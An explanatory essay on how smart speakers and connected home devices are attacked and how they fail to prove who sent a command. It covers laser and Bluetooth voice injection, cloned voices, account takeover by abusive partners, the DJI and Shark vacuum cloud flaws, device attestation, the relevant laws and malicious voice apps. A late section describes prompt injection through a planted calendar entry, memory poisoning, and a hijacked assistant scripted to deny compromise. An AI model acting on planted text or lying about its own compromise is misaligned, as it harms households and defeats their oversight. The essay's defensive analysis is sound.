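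A laser can deliver commands from much further away. Sugawara and colleagues found that the microphones in phones and speakers respond to laser light as if it were sound. The light produces a current in the microphone's chip and probably also makes the diaphragm vibrate. By varying the laser's brightness to match a recorded command, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor they tested in, using no more power than a legal laser pointer. They counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row.

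Most of the other devices needed a stronger laser, and performance dropped sharply with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. In the most realistic test, the researchers worked at night from a bell tower and controlled a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away, through double glazing. They needed a telephoto lens, a telescope and a precise tripod, and a closed curtain would probably have stopped the attack.

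The researchers told Google, Amazon and other companies before making their findings public in November 2019, but they report no fixes in their paper. They suggest putting a light-blocking barrier in front of the microphone, or having the speaker ignore any command that only one of its microphones picks up. The second defense is weaker because a wide enough beam can hit all the microphones at once.

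A speaker can also act on commands played through its own loudspeaker. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) connected a laptop to an Echo Dot by Bluetooth and played synthetic speech through it, and the Echo carried out the spoken commands. Pairing took about 25 seconds and needed no PIN, so a visitor could do it while the host was out of the room and reconnect days later. In tests at three homes, the researchers reconnected from outside every time, twice from 8 metres away through two walls.

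They switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts and called a chosen phone number in 11 of 15. Both results relied on a flaw that stopped the Echo from lowering its volume after it heard the wake word. The paper's headline 99% success rate also requires several objects close to the Echo to reflect its sound back. Unlike the laser and ultrasound attacks, this one is easy to hear. Everyone in the Echo's room heard the command, but nobody two or more rooms away did.

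Reports of Amazon's response are inconsistent. Threatpost wrote in March 2022 that Amazon had patched the flaw, but the company statement it printed covers only skills (Alexa's add-on voice apps) that used long silences to keep running. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* adds that radio stations can no longer deliver the commands. It also suggests that the Bluetooth attack depended on skills, but Esposito and colleagues describe it differently. The Bluetooth attack may well still work. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (2026) says that someone who managed to pair a device could take control with recorded sounds, although it finds no widely known, unpatched way to take over current Alexa devices remotely.

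In a block of flats, such an attacker could easily be in the neighbour's kitchen, 8 metres and two walls away, although BGR reassures readers that the attacker would have to be on their property. John Bambenek, a security researcher quoted by Threatpost, thought people experiencing domestic violence were most at risk, which makes sense, since an abuser has probably had plenty of chances to pair a phone.

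Even a silent command can leave a recording. Sugawara and colleagues checked some of their laser commands by reading the transcriptions in the account's command log, and Zhang and colleagues used the Echo's log to play back what its microphone had picked up. If a product keeps recordings, the household might find an unfamiliar voice from a time when nobody in the room heard anyone speak. A misheard television wouldn't explain this, because people in the room would have heard it too. But the voice won't sound unfamiliar if the attacker has copied a resident's.

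### How voice matching works

Some assistants use voice matching to try to recognise who is talking. A resident first enrols by reading out a few phrases, which the software converts into a set of numbers that describes their voice. When somebody later makes a request, the software converts their speech in the same way and compares the two sets to get a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the speaker as that resident.

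The system makes a false acceptance when someone from outside the household scores above the threshold, and a false rejection when a resident scores below it, perhaps because she has a cold or the tap is running. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Suppose a household gives 30 commands a day and the software falsely rejects 2% of them. That is about 18 refusals a month, which few people would accept for the kitchen light. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to set the threshold low, or to use voice matching only for things like choosing whose calendar to read out.

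An attacker can raise the chance of a false acceptance by trying repeatedly. If a random voice has a 1% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 89 different voices has a 59% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁹) of getting at least one accepted, assuming each voice passes or fails independently.

### Synthetic and cloned voices

Zhang and colleagues tried 89 synthetic voices on an iPhone 4s, and 35 of them woke Siri. They had enrolled another synthetic voice as the phone's owner, which may have made a match more likely. Sugawara and colleagues ran a fairer test by enrolling a real woman's voice on four phones and tablets. They tried only 18 English voices from an online text-to-speech service and found a match for each device.

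Zhang and colleagues also found that Apple's and Google's software checked the speaker's voice only for the wake word. Once a matching voice had said "Hey Siri", a different voice could give the command. An attacker therefore needed only a recording of the wake phrase, which the owner said every day, and could even assemble it from other words the owner had said. The researchers woke Siri with a phrase spliced together from "he", "cake", "city" and "carry".

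These tests used stock voices and spliced recordings. Software can now clone a particular person's voice from a short sample, so an attacker no longer needs one of 18 stock voices to sound similar enough. Voice matching has presumably improved too, so the old success rates are a poor guide to current products. Neither Google nor Amazon seems to publish how often a good clone of a resident's voice gets past its current speakers. Without that figure, a voice match is weak evidence that a resident gave the command.

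A voice match may not control access to anything important. In 2022, Esposito and colleagues wrote that Alexa offered voice training but didn't use it to restrict actions, because known attacks could fool such checks. Products change, so the easiest way to test an assistant is to have a visitor ask it to do something that only a resident should be able to do.

Detectors of forged speech can also make both kinds of mistake, and their published results are hard to apply to a home. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ultrasonic commands, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but every recording was of "Hey Siri" spoken by one of two speech programs. EarArray, a detector described in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, and reportedly detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy.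 If a detector like this wrongly flagged 1% of genuine commands, a household that gave 30 commands a day would get a false alarm roughly every three days, and almost every alarm would be false because real attacks are so rare.

Both detectors look for signs of ultrasound, so neither would detect a cloned voice playing from an ordinary phone. To catch cloned voices, Esposito and colleagues recommend training a detector on human, synthetic and replayed commands, recorded through microphones like the Echo's in several positions. This would probably work better than training on clean audio files, since rooms and loudspeakers change the sound. The detector would still need retraining as cloning software improved.

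### PINs, phones and liveness checks

A correct spoken PIN doesn't prove that a command came from a resident. Someone may have overheard a resident say it, or a voice app that imitates the assistant may have asked for it. If the software allows unlimited attempts, an attacker can also guess it. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that spoke one four-digit code after another to a Google Home connected to an August smart lock. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 codes would take about 36 hours. The door unlocked when the program reached the right code.

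Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app, so someone guessing a random four-digit code had a 3 in 10,000 chance. Google left PIN checks to lock makers, and August, one of those makers, set no limit on attempts. Anyone at home would probably notice a speaker announcing for hours that the security code was incorrect, unless the attacker had turned the volume down first. A PIN also protects only the commands that require one, and the researchers found that voice commands for garage doors often didn't.

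The location of residents' phones is weaker evidence of who gave a command, but it can help when the house is empty. If every resident's phone is somewhere else, a spoken command to open the window is very suspicious. If a phone is in the kitchen, the command might have come from its owner or from the television.

Approval tapped in a phone app is stronger evidence than a voice command that someone in the household made the request, because playing a sound to a speaker doesn't unlock anyone's phone. In Sugawara and colleagues' study, Siri and the Alexa app on phones and tablets required the user to unlock the device before they would open a front door. An intruder with a stolen login could still approve the command, and a resident might approve it without reading it.

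Liveness checks test whether a living person is talking. They can look for low frequencies that electronic loudspeakers produce and human voices don't, or detect the airflow from a mouth, although the Echo Dot didn't have the sensor for this in 2022. The assistant could also ask a simple random question, which should stop an attacker who is using a laser through a closed window and can't hear the question. But a burglar shouting through the letterbox would pass all of these checks.

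The burden on legitimate users differs a good deal:

| Proof | Guests | Children | Disabled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice match | Fail unless they enrol | May have to enrol again as their voices change | May fail often if illness or tiredness affects their speech |
| Spoken PIN | Have to learn it, and still know it after they leave | May tell their friends | Difficult for some people with memory or speech problems |
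| Nearby phone | Usually need a resident at home | May fail when home alone without a phone | Have to keep a phone close by |
| Tap in an app | Need access to the app or a resident's help | Need a phone | May be impossible for someone who can't use a touchscreen |
| Liveness check | Little extra effort | Little extra effort | May fail if they talk through a speech device |

The last entry is the most troubling because somebody who can't speak may use a device that turns typing into speech. Their genuine commands are then synthetic speech from a loudspeaker, which the detector is supposed to reject. Requiring proof for every command would be worst for the people who rely on the assistant most. It makes more sense to let anyone turn on a lamp but require a PIN or a tap for locks and windows, so that people who can't use one can use the other.

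### Telling a command from background speech

An assistant also has to recognize when something it hears, such as a line in a film or a remark to a friend, isn't a request. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested ultrasound, tested this with videos of scenes they scripted and acted out in a home. They scored decisions on 17 clips. The right response to 14 of them was to take no action. Two others showed clear commands, and one showed a person falling, which called for an emergency alert.

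The researchers wrote down how simple detectors, which react to wake words, body positions or text on a screen, would respond to 17 clips, without running any. The detectors would act in all 17, including the 14 where they shouldn't, because every scene contained something that would set one off. The result shows that these mistakes are possible but not how often they happen in a real home.

The multimodal models tested, which process video or sound as well as text, had the opposite problem. A vision model carried out neither command and missed the fall. Giving it a transcript of the speech made it act wrongly in 4 of the 14 clips. A model that could also hear usually asked the user what to do, but it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips across repeated runs. Eight of the nine arrangements of models carried out none of the three necessary actions, the ninth carried out only one, and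 all nine missed the fall.

Overall accuracy hides this failure. A program that never acted would be right in 14 of 17 clips (82%), and no arrangement did better. The researchers therefore propose combining the detectors with the vision model. If something always picked whichever of the two was right, the combination would score 16 of 17 (94.1%). They present this as an upper bound and haven't built anything to do the picking. The bound isn't very informative, because the same perfect picker would score 100% if it chose between a program that always acted and one that never did.

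With so few clips, the results could easily change. A model that handled 63% of genuine commands and emergencies correctly would still fail on all three clips about one time in 20. The researchers also wrote the scenes and decided the right answers themselves, and they didn't test Gemini for Home or Alexa+. The clips also don't show whether a command came from a resident. A stranger who clearly told the assistant to open the door could look just like one of the two genuine commands.

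## Whether the account, the cloud service and the device are authentic

If an attacker takes over the account, a vendor's cloud or the device itself, the attacker's commands arrive with valid credentials, and the assistant has no obvious reason to refuse them.

### Who else can log in

The easiest way into an account is a password that its owner has also used elsewhere. Criminals collect email addresses and passwords from breached websites and run software that tries them on other services, a technique called credential stuffing. In a 2023 complaint against Ring, Amazon's camera and doorbell company, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that attackers used credential stuffing and password guessing to get into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020. According to the complaint, the attackers took further actions in at least 910 of those accounts, such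 as watching video.

An attacker can also get into an account without logging in, by stealing a session token. This is a long random string that the service gives the user's browser or app at login. The browser or app sends it with each request so the user doesn't have to log in again. Malware on a laptop can copy the token, and anyone who has the copy can usually use the account. Changing the password ends existing sessions on some services but not on others.

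Linked services add more logins to protect. A household that connects its Nuki lock to Google Home has given Google a token for the Nuki account, and a strong Google password doesn't protect a Nuki account with a weak password. People also forget these links. Home Assistant lets users create access tokens that last ten years, so a token made for an abandoned project could still control the heating years later.

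A former partner or housemate may not need any of these tricks. In *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held interviews and focus groups with 89 people, both survivors and professionals who work with them, to study how abusers use technology. They describe many of the abusers as "UI-bound" adversaries, who used only a product's ordinary screens and buttons. These abusers knew the password, could guess the answers to security questions, or owned the account. Such an attacker knows the victim and needs no technical skill, while security engineers usually design against skilled strangers.

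The New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018) describes this abuse in homes, based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off, another's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Both sources are qualitative, so they show how this abuse works but not how common it is.

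The person who installed the devices often holds the main account, so the partner who stays in the house may be unable to remove that person's access. She may have to reset each device and set it up again under her own account. Removing someone also alerts them that they have been noticed, which can be dangerous, so organisations that support victims generally advise making a safety plan before changing any settings.

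### What better logins can and cannot do

Two-step login requires something besides the password, such as a code from an app. It stops most credential stuffing, because the attacker's list of stolen passwords doesn't contain the code. A convincing fake login page can still collect the code and pass it to the real service within seconds.

A passkey lets a user log in without a password. The user's phone or password manager creates a pair of mathematically related keys for one website, keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. At login, the website sends a random number. Once the user unlocks the phone, it signs the number with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. There is no password to reuse, and the browser won't offer the passkey to a fake site because the address is different. But if the account still accepts a password, an attacker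 can log in with a stolen one.

Neither method helps against a partner who knows the phone's unlock code, or who added their own passkey while they lived there. The household has to find and remove that access. Many services list active sessions, but they often show members of the home on a separate page and linked services on another.

Letting a login control only one device limits what a thief can do with it. If a dog walker's login operates only the front door, neither the dog walker nor someone who steals their phone can use it to turn on the boiler.

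| Measure | Reused password | Stolen session | Former partner who is still a member | Flaw in a vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step login | Usually stops it | No help | No help | No help |
| Passkey | Stops it if the password no longer works | No help | No help | No help |
| Session list | May show the intruder | May show it, or may show only the device it came from | Often on another page | Shows nothing |
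| Access limited to one device | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Helps only if the cloud enforces the limit |

The last column is discouraging, and in 2026 two makers of robot vacuums showed how what it describes can happen. AI assistants can control many robot vacuums, and the makers' cloud services work much like those for locks and blinds.

### The DJI Romo vacuums

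The Romo is a robot vacuum with a camera and microphones, sold by the drone maker DJI. Sammy Azdoufal told The Verge that he wanted to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller because it sounded fun (reproduced in Digitpatrox, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*). He used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write his own remote-control app (Sims, *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*). To connect to DJI's servers, he extracted the security token meant to prove he owned his particular robot (Fortune, 2026).

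The Romo communicates through MQTT, a common messaging system for connected devices. Each device publishes messages under its own heading, or topic, on a central server called a broker, and anyone who subscribes to the topic receives them. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) reports that the broker verified Azdoufal's token but didn't properly restrict which topics he could subscribe to.

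His app therefore began to receive messages from other people's robots. Each robot sent one every three seconds, with its serial number, the room it was cleaning and any obstacles it had met. After nine minutes his laptop had catalogued about 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected over 100,000 messages, according to Root.cz's *Robotické vysavače DJI se dají snadno ovládnout a mají dokonce mikrofony*. The 7,000 in many headlines is this device count rounded up. DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, brought the total above 10,000 devices.

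The same access covered live video, sound and floor plans, and Azdoufal could estimate a robot's location from its internet address. Business Standard adds that the access reportedly bypassed the camera's PIN in some cases. Azdoufal tested the remote control and video on a friend's robot. He received messages from the thousands of other devices, and the evidence that he could have driven them too is that the broker treated them all alike.

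DJI told reporters that it had already found the problem and was partway through fixing it. It changed its servers in early February, and owners didn't have to do anything, but DroneXL (2026) reported on February 17 that one more vulnerability was still unfixed. DroneXL also points out that DJI had a similar failure in 2017, when, as with the Romo, the permissions failed even though the encryption worked. DJI later paid Azdoufal $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

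As Sims reports, DJI also claimed that very few users had exploited the flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers. Only DJI has the records to check this. Even DJI's claim implies that some of those users may not have been researchers, which is worrying because the device has a camera and can move around.

### The Shark vacuums

The second case, involving SharkNinja's Shark vacuums, gave an attacker more power and took longer to fix. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 opened a Shark robot he owned, got full control of its software through the circuit board, and found its certificate and private key stored as ordinary files. The certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to that particular vacuum. The robot uses the certificate and private key to prove its identity to SharkNinja's broker, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

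The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) describes an authentic certificate whose policy didn't limit it to the robot it came from. The broker correctly accepted the certificate, but anyone who presented it could read messages from every Shark device in the same AWS region and publish messages to them.

Besides starting and stopping the vacuum, messages could use a remote-command feature in Shark's software, which took text from one field of a message and ran it with full control of the robot. An attacker could therefore watch through the camera, drive the robot, copy the map of the house and read the Wi-Fi password. Someone nearby could have used that password to join the home network, which may also include a local hub for lights and locks.

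While watching one AWS region for 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) sent a type of response that he took to mean the device supported the remote-command feature. Tom's Hardware describes these as replies to a probe, while The Hacker News says only that he observed the devices replying. He tested the attack only on a handful of vacuums he had bought, and took over one that was a different model from the one that supplied the certificate. That the attack would have worked on hundreds of thousands of robots is an inference from their responses. It is a fairly good inference, and the true number may well be higher, because he wouldn't have counted robots that were offline or silent that day.

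The model he took over was newer, and its own certificate had the correct limits, so it couldn't be used to attack other robots. But it still carried out commands from a robot whose certificate had no such limits. An expert who examined that vacuum and its certificate would have found the identity check in order, even though the owner was still vulnerable.

According to The Hacker News, tokay0 contacted SharkNinja on March 1 and sent details of the flaw on March 11. The company acknowledged them the next day, told him on April 27 that it was reviewing the report, and on July 3 promised to give a completion date by July 10. It didn't, and he published his findings on July 13, leaving out the scripts that would have made the attack easy to copy. He also says the company played down how serious the flaw was. AWS offers an automatic audit that checks for this kind of policy and rates it critical,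 so SharkNinja could have found the problem without him.

The flaw appears to be fixed. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware on July 21 that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", and *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the patch to July 20. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test confirming the fix. SharkNinja's statement doesn't mention the remote-command feature. If the company corrected only the policy, the robots will still run any command sent by someone with the right permissions, including an intruder in the company's own cloud account.

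Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers. But an owner would have seen few signs of an attack. An attacker would not have logged in to the owner's account, so the session list would have looked normal, and the robot was the real product running the maker's software. The owner might have noticed the vacuum starting at an odd hour, but an attacker who only watched the camera might have left no sign in the house. The clearest evidence, one robot subscribing to messages from all the others, would have been at the broker, where only SharkNinja could see it.

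### Why a genuine certificate did not protect anyone

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted by Rogerson, calls the Shark case a classic failure to separate the two. The broker correctly authenticated one vacuum, or at least someone who held its key, but then allowed that vacuum to command the others.

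The missing check is simple to state. For a message from device *a* to a topic that belongs to device *b*, the broker should require

valid(*a*) and permitted(*a*, *b*)

where permitted(*a*, *b*) is normally true only when *a* and *b* are the same device. SharkNinja's broker checked the first condition, and for the older certificates the second was true for every *b* in the region. DJI's servers made much the same mistake with a token.

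With this mistake, every extra device makes the system weaker. An attacker can use any robot with a badly limited certificate, including one bought second-hand, instead of breaking into the victim's vacuum. Better encryption wouldn't have helped, since the system accepted the attacker's connection, and neither would a stronger password on the victim's account.

Shuttleworth argues that each weakness might have looked minor when tested separately. The robot's key was easy to extract, the cloud gave that key too much authority, and the software ran commands from the cloud. This is a fair point about testing, but the key's excessive authority matters most here. If the policy had been right, the stolen key would have given tokay0 control only of a vacuum he already owned.

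### Secure boot and signed updates

A third party can also take over one device by changing its software. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. The first program a chip runs is fixed at the factory, along with the maker's public key or a fingerprint of it. That program checks the maker's signature on the next program before starting it. Each program then checks the next in the same way until the device is running. If someone has altered a program, its signature doesn't match and the device won't start it.

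Passing this test proves that the programs carried the maker's signature when the device started, but not that they are free of flaws or that nobody has exploited one since. Good boot protection would have made it much harder for tokay0 to get the key out of his own robot, but it wouldn't have protected the robots receiving the commands, because the remote-command feature was part of the software that SharkNinja shipped.

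With signed updates, the maker signs each new version of the software, and the device checks the signature before installing it. The device should also refuse to go back to an older version, because an old update with a known security flaw still has a valid signature.

Some makers don't have their devices check that updates are authentic. According to a bulletin from CERT@VDE, a German organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws, several Ecovacs Deebot vacuums and base stations could download code without checking its integrity, and the password for the Wi-Fi link between vacuum and base station was easy to derive. An attacker could have used these flaws to send the devices malicious updates. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed another product whose updates had no signature check (*CVE-2026-22097*, 2026). That flaw has a severity score of 9.3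 out of 10.

A signature doesn't help if an intruder has access to the maker's signing system, because a malicious update will pass the signature check. Owners also have to receive the genuine updates. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of flaws in two Eufy vacuums in 2026, Vacuum Wars advised owners to check that they had firmware version 1.6.4 or later. The DJI and Shark flaws were on the companies' servers, so the robots needed no update, but owners had no version number to check.

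### How a Matter device proves what it is

Attestation is a cryptographic proof that a device is of a stated make, or that it runs stated software. The Matter standard requires proof of make when somebody adds a device to their home. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, designed the procedure to expose counterfeits.

1. At the factory, the maker gives each device a private key and a matching certificate, which contains the public key and numbers for the vendor and the product. An intermediate certificate signs the device's certificate, and a root certificate signs the intermediate one. This is the certificate chain.
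2. In the home, the user scans the setup code. The phone or hub opens an encrypted session with the device, asks for the certificates and sends a challenge, a new random number *n* of 32 bytes.
3. The device puts together a message *E*, which contains *n* and a declaration, signed by the Alliance, that this type of product passed certification. It adds a value *c* that both sides have derived from the encrypted session, and signs the result with its private key *k*:

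   σ = Sign(*k*, *E* ‖ *c*)

   where ‖ means that one follows the other.
4. The phone or hub checks σ with the public key from the certificate. A recording of an earlier exchange would fail because *n* is new each time, and a signature copied from another session would fail because *c* would be different.
5. It then checks the chain up to the root, and that the root is one the Alliance recognises. For this it can consult the Distributed Compliance Ledger, a shared database of approved roots and certified products. It also checks that the vendor and product numbers agree with the declaration.

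If every step succeeds, this proves only that something holding the private key of a certified product took part in this session. That helps the user detect a fake lock from an online marketplace.

Matter's device attestation check doesn't prove that the device's software is unaltered. Matter lets a device include information about its firmware in the message it signs, but doesn't require it. The check also can't distinguish the device from a computer with a copy of its key. Makers can put the key in a protected chip that signs messages without releasing the key, so that an attacker has to control the device itself to use it. Some setup apps let the user continue after a failed check, which weakens even the protection against counterfeits.

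Attestation happens at setup, so it doesn't verify who sends commands later. Matter does that with a second certificate, issued by the household's own system, and an access list stored on the device. The list specifies which controllers may read the device's state, operate it or change its settings. The vacuums' clouds lacked this check. But a third party who takes over a controller on the list gets its permissions, and so does a hijacked assistant.

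Matter commands can also travel entirely within the house, without going through the maker's cloud. But many devices still connect to that cloud for the maker's app or for updates, and attestation doesn't cover that connection. A Matter vacuum with Shark's cloud flaw would have passed all five steps.

### What the law requires

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act and its regulations have imposed three security requirements on most consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network since April 29, 2024. A product can't have a default password that is shared by every unit or easy to guess. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say when people who report them can expect an acknowledgement and status updates. It must also publish how long the product will receive security updates, although it can choose the period.

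The British requirements do not include secure boot, two-step login or correct permissions in the cloud. SharkNinja had a disclosure policy and acknowledged tokay0's report within a day, so a company could meet the requirements and still have the Shark flaw.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it doesn't apply until December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers will have to protect products against unauthorised access, sell them with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A flaw like SharkNinja's would very probably break these rules. The Act classes smart-home assistants and smart locks as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment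 unless they follow recognised standards.

One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting, send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it, and inform affected users. This gives households a new source of evidence, but it might not have helped with the vacuums, because manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated. Since August 2025, the EU's older rules for radio equipment have also required internet-connected wireless products to include safeguards for networks and personal data.

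The United States has no equivalent general law. Its Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was still setting it up in the autumn of 2026, so a speaker's lack of a label is not yet evidence against it. Under the plan, products that meet the security criteria will carry the mark and a code that links to details such as how long the maker will support them.

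The FCC has acted faster on where products come from, restricting new foreign-made robot vacuums, though companies can apply for exemptions. An expert quoted by Consumer Reports complains that the exemption process contains "not one question about encryption, or authentication". It covers plans to move manufacturing to the United States, but information about those plans would not have revealed a badly written policy in SharkNinja's AWS account.

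## Why the assistant cannot vouch for itself

A smart speaker can pass every check of its certificates and software even when its assistant has been hijacked, so a worried user may ask the assistant whether somebody has taken control of it. The assistant will almost certainly say no. That answer is very weak evidence that it is safe, as are many of the voices, lights and secret images that companies have offered as reassurance.

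### Asking the assistant

The case against relying on the answer has four premises:

1. The user hears only what the assistant outputs.
2. A third party who controls that output can choose the answer.
3. A third party who wants to stay hidden will choose "no".
4. An assistant that nobody has compromised also answers "no".

The user therefore hears "no" in both cases, and hearing it shouldn't change their mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. If C means that the assistant is compromised and N means that it answers "no", then

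P(C | N) / P(not C | N) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(N | C) / P(N | not C)]

The left side is the odds that the assistant is compromised given its answer, and the first bracket is the odds before it answered. If the assistant is equally likely to say "no" whether or not it is compromised, the second bracket equals 1 and the odds stay the same. A longer answer doesn't help, since a language model can write a convincing paragraph about its security whether or not the paragraph is true.

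Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute, because a third party may control only part of the output. For example, a planted calendar title that gets Gemini to open the window need not include instructions for answering later questions. If the user then asked "Did you just open the window?", Gemini might well answer yes, provided the command was still in its context.

Suppose a user notices something odd and puts the chance of a compromise at 10%. Suppose also that, when asked, a compromised assistant admits it half the time, because the third party forgot to script a denial, and an uncompromised one falsely admits it 1% of the time. A "no" then lowers the chance to about 5%, while a "yes" raises it to about 85%. These numbers are invented, but an admission will be much stronger evidence than a denial as long as false admissions are rare. Leading questions may make them more common, since language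 models tend to agree with people. A specific, neutral question is better, such as "What was the last command you sent to a device, and what prompted it?"

An honest answer about why the assistant acted would be especially useful when someone has poisoned its memory, because the answer might reveal the false preference behind the action. But the attacker can prevent such an answer by adding one more sentence to the planted text, so questioning the assistant works only against careless attackers.

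The assistant may also answer truthfully but lack the information the user needs. If a former partner opens the window directly from a phone app, the assistant can correctly say that it didn't open the window but may have no record of who did.

### Voice apps that imitated the assistant

For several years, a third party could talk to people through their smart speakers without compromising the assistant. Amazon and Google let outside developers publish voice apps, which Amazon called skills and Google called actions. A user could start one by saying its name, without installing anything. Amazon's or Google's cloud then sent the request to the developer's server, and the speaker read out the reply.

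*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) analysed Alexa's mistakes on 11,460 speech samples and found that Alexa consistently misheard certain words in the same way. A developer could therefore give a skill the misheard name and receive users who had asked for a different one, which the paper called skill squatting. It also showed that an attacker could target a particular demographic group this way.

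Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), a different team from those that tested ultrasound and background speech, found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* that Alexa could open the wrong skill even when it heard the command correctly. Alexa chose the skill whose name matched the most words, so "open cat facts please" would launch a skill called "cat facts please" instead of "cat facts". Adding "please" worked against all ten Alexa skills they tried. Google blocked names containing "please" but accepted "plese", which sounds the same and worked ten times out of ten.

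The team then published four skills that imitated a popular skill for sleep sounds. They report in their summary that more than 2,699 people used them in a month, though the figures in their table of results for individual skills add up to only 1,072. Some users gave commands that made sense only for the original skill, which is fairly good evidence that they thought they were using it. The researchers also scanned 19,670 Alexa skills and found 4,718 with names that someone could confuse with another skill's. Most of these were probably innocent, since 66 skills were called "cat facts".

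A skill could also appear to close while still running. The developer's server sent back words for Alexa to speak, along with a separate setting that ended the session. A malicious skill could say "Goodbye", leave the session open and play silence. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this could keep a skill running for 192 seconds on Alexa and 384 on Google Home, and for longer if anyone in the room spoke. If the user asked for another skill during that time, the first one could answer in its place.

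Saying "stop" didn't reliably end the session on Alexa, because Alexa passed the word to the skill, which was supposed to close itself. Alexa handled only "exit" itself. In a survey of 156 speaker owners, 91% of the Alexa users said they used "stop" and 14% "exit". About 30% of all respondents had had trouble closing a skill, and 28% had opened the wrong one.

In *Smart Spies* (2019), the security firm SRLabs demonstrated attacks that used these weaknesses on both platforms. One app said that it wasn't available in the user's country, stayed silent for a while, then announced a security update and asked for the user's password. Another said goodbye but kept sending the developer transcripts of what people said. On Google Home, this could continue until nobody had spoken for about 30 seconds. Amazon and Google had reviewed harmless versions of the apps, and the later changes didn't trigger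 a second review. The attacks still worked when SRLabs tried them again in December, six weeks after making them public.

### What replaced those apps

Google ended this kind of app on June 13, 2023, when both users and developers lost access, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*.

In 2025 an Amazon spokesperson told Lowpass that developers could still build skills for the original Alexa and then ask for them to be available in Alexa+. It is hard to tell from a few spoken words which skill a user wants. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that uses people's activity on websites and phone apps. The filter secured about 91% of the skills that people would need, but its false acceptance rate was about 20%.

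Alexa+ also has a newer kind of extension, called an add-on. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* say that customers should be able to complete their task with Alexa, without going to another app or website. Because Alexa itself presents what the developer's server returns, a dishonest developer has less reason to imitate Alexa, and the user has a harder time knowing whose words they are hearing.

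Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, updated in July 2026, address some of this by requiring add-ons to attribute factual information to a named source. Amazon also says it will reject any add-on that collects private personal information by voice, which would rule out the SRLabs password trick. But Amazon certifies an add-on before it goes live, and the add-on runs at an address the developer supplies, so its replies could presumably change afterwards, as they did in 2019.

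The same rules require, for good reason, a four-digit spoken code for purchases over $100 and for sensitive banking functions. But this gets people used to saying a code whenever a familiar voice asks for one.

### Voices, lights and switches

Google once tried to make its assistant recognisable by sound. The assistant announced each voice app with a set phrase and a special tone, and spoke in a different accent from the apps. Zhang and colleagues recorded the phrase and tone and played them from their own app, and participants in their study couldn't detect the substitution. A loudspeaker can play any sound, so no sound from it can prove which program produced it.

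A status light can be better evidence than what the assistant says. The light on an Echo shows whether the device is listening or speaking, but *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that it doesn't show which skill the user is talking to. It can still expose an app that says goodbye but keeps running, because the light stays on until the app closes. HotHardware's *These Alexa And Google Home Spying And Phishing Hacks Are Live* notes that in SRLabs' video the ring on the speaker stayed lit after the app seemed to have finished.

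Few people used the light, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked owners how they knew that a conversation had ended, only 25% of Echo owners and 18% of Google Home owners mentioned it. The others relied on a goodbye or on silence, both of which the app controlled.

The light was trustworthy because a voice app had no control over it. Someone who has taken over the speaker's own software may be able to turn it off, depending on the wiring. A manufacturer can put the light on the microphone's power supply, so that the microphone can't get power unless the light is on, or it can let software control the light separately. The two designs look the same from outside, so a household has to trust the manufacturer's description or find someone who has taken the speaker apart.

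Microphone switches vary in the same way. Some can physically break the circuit, while others may only signal the software to stop listening. A user can test the switch by turning the microphone off and saying the wake word. If the assistant answers, the switch doesn't work. If it doesn't answer, the microphone may be off, or the software may be listening without responding.

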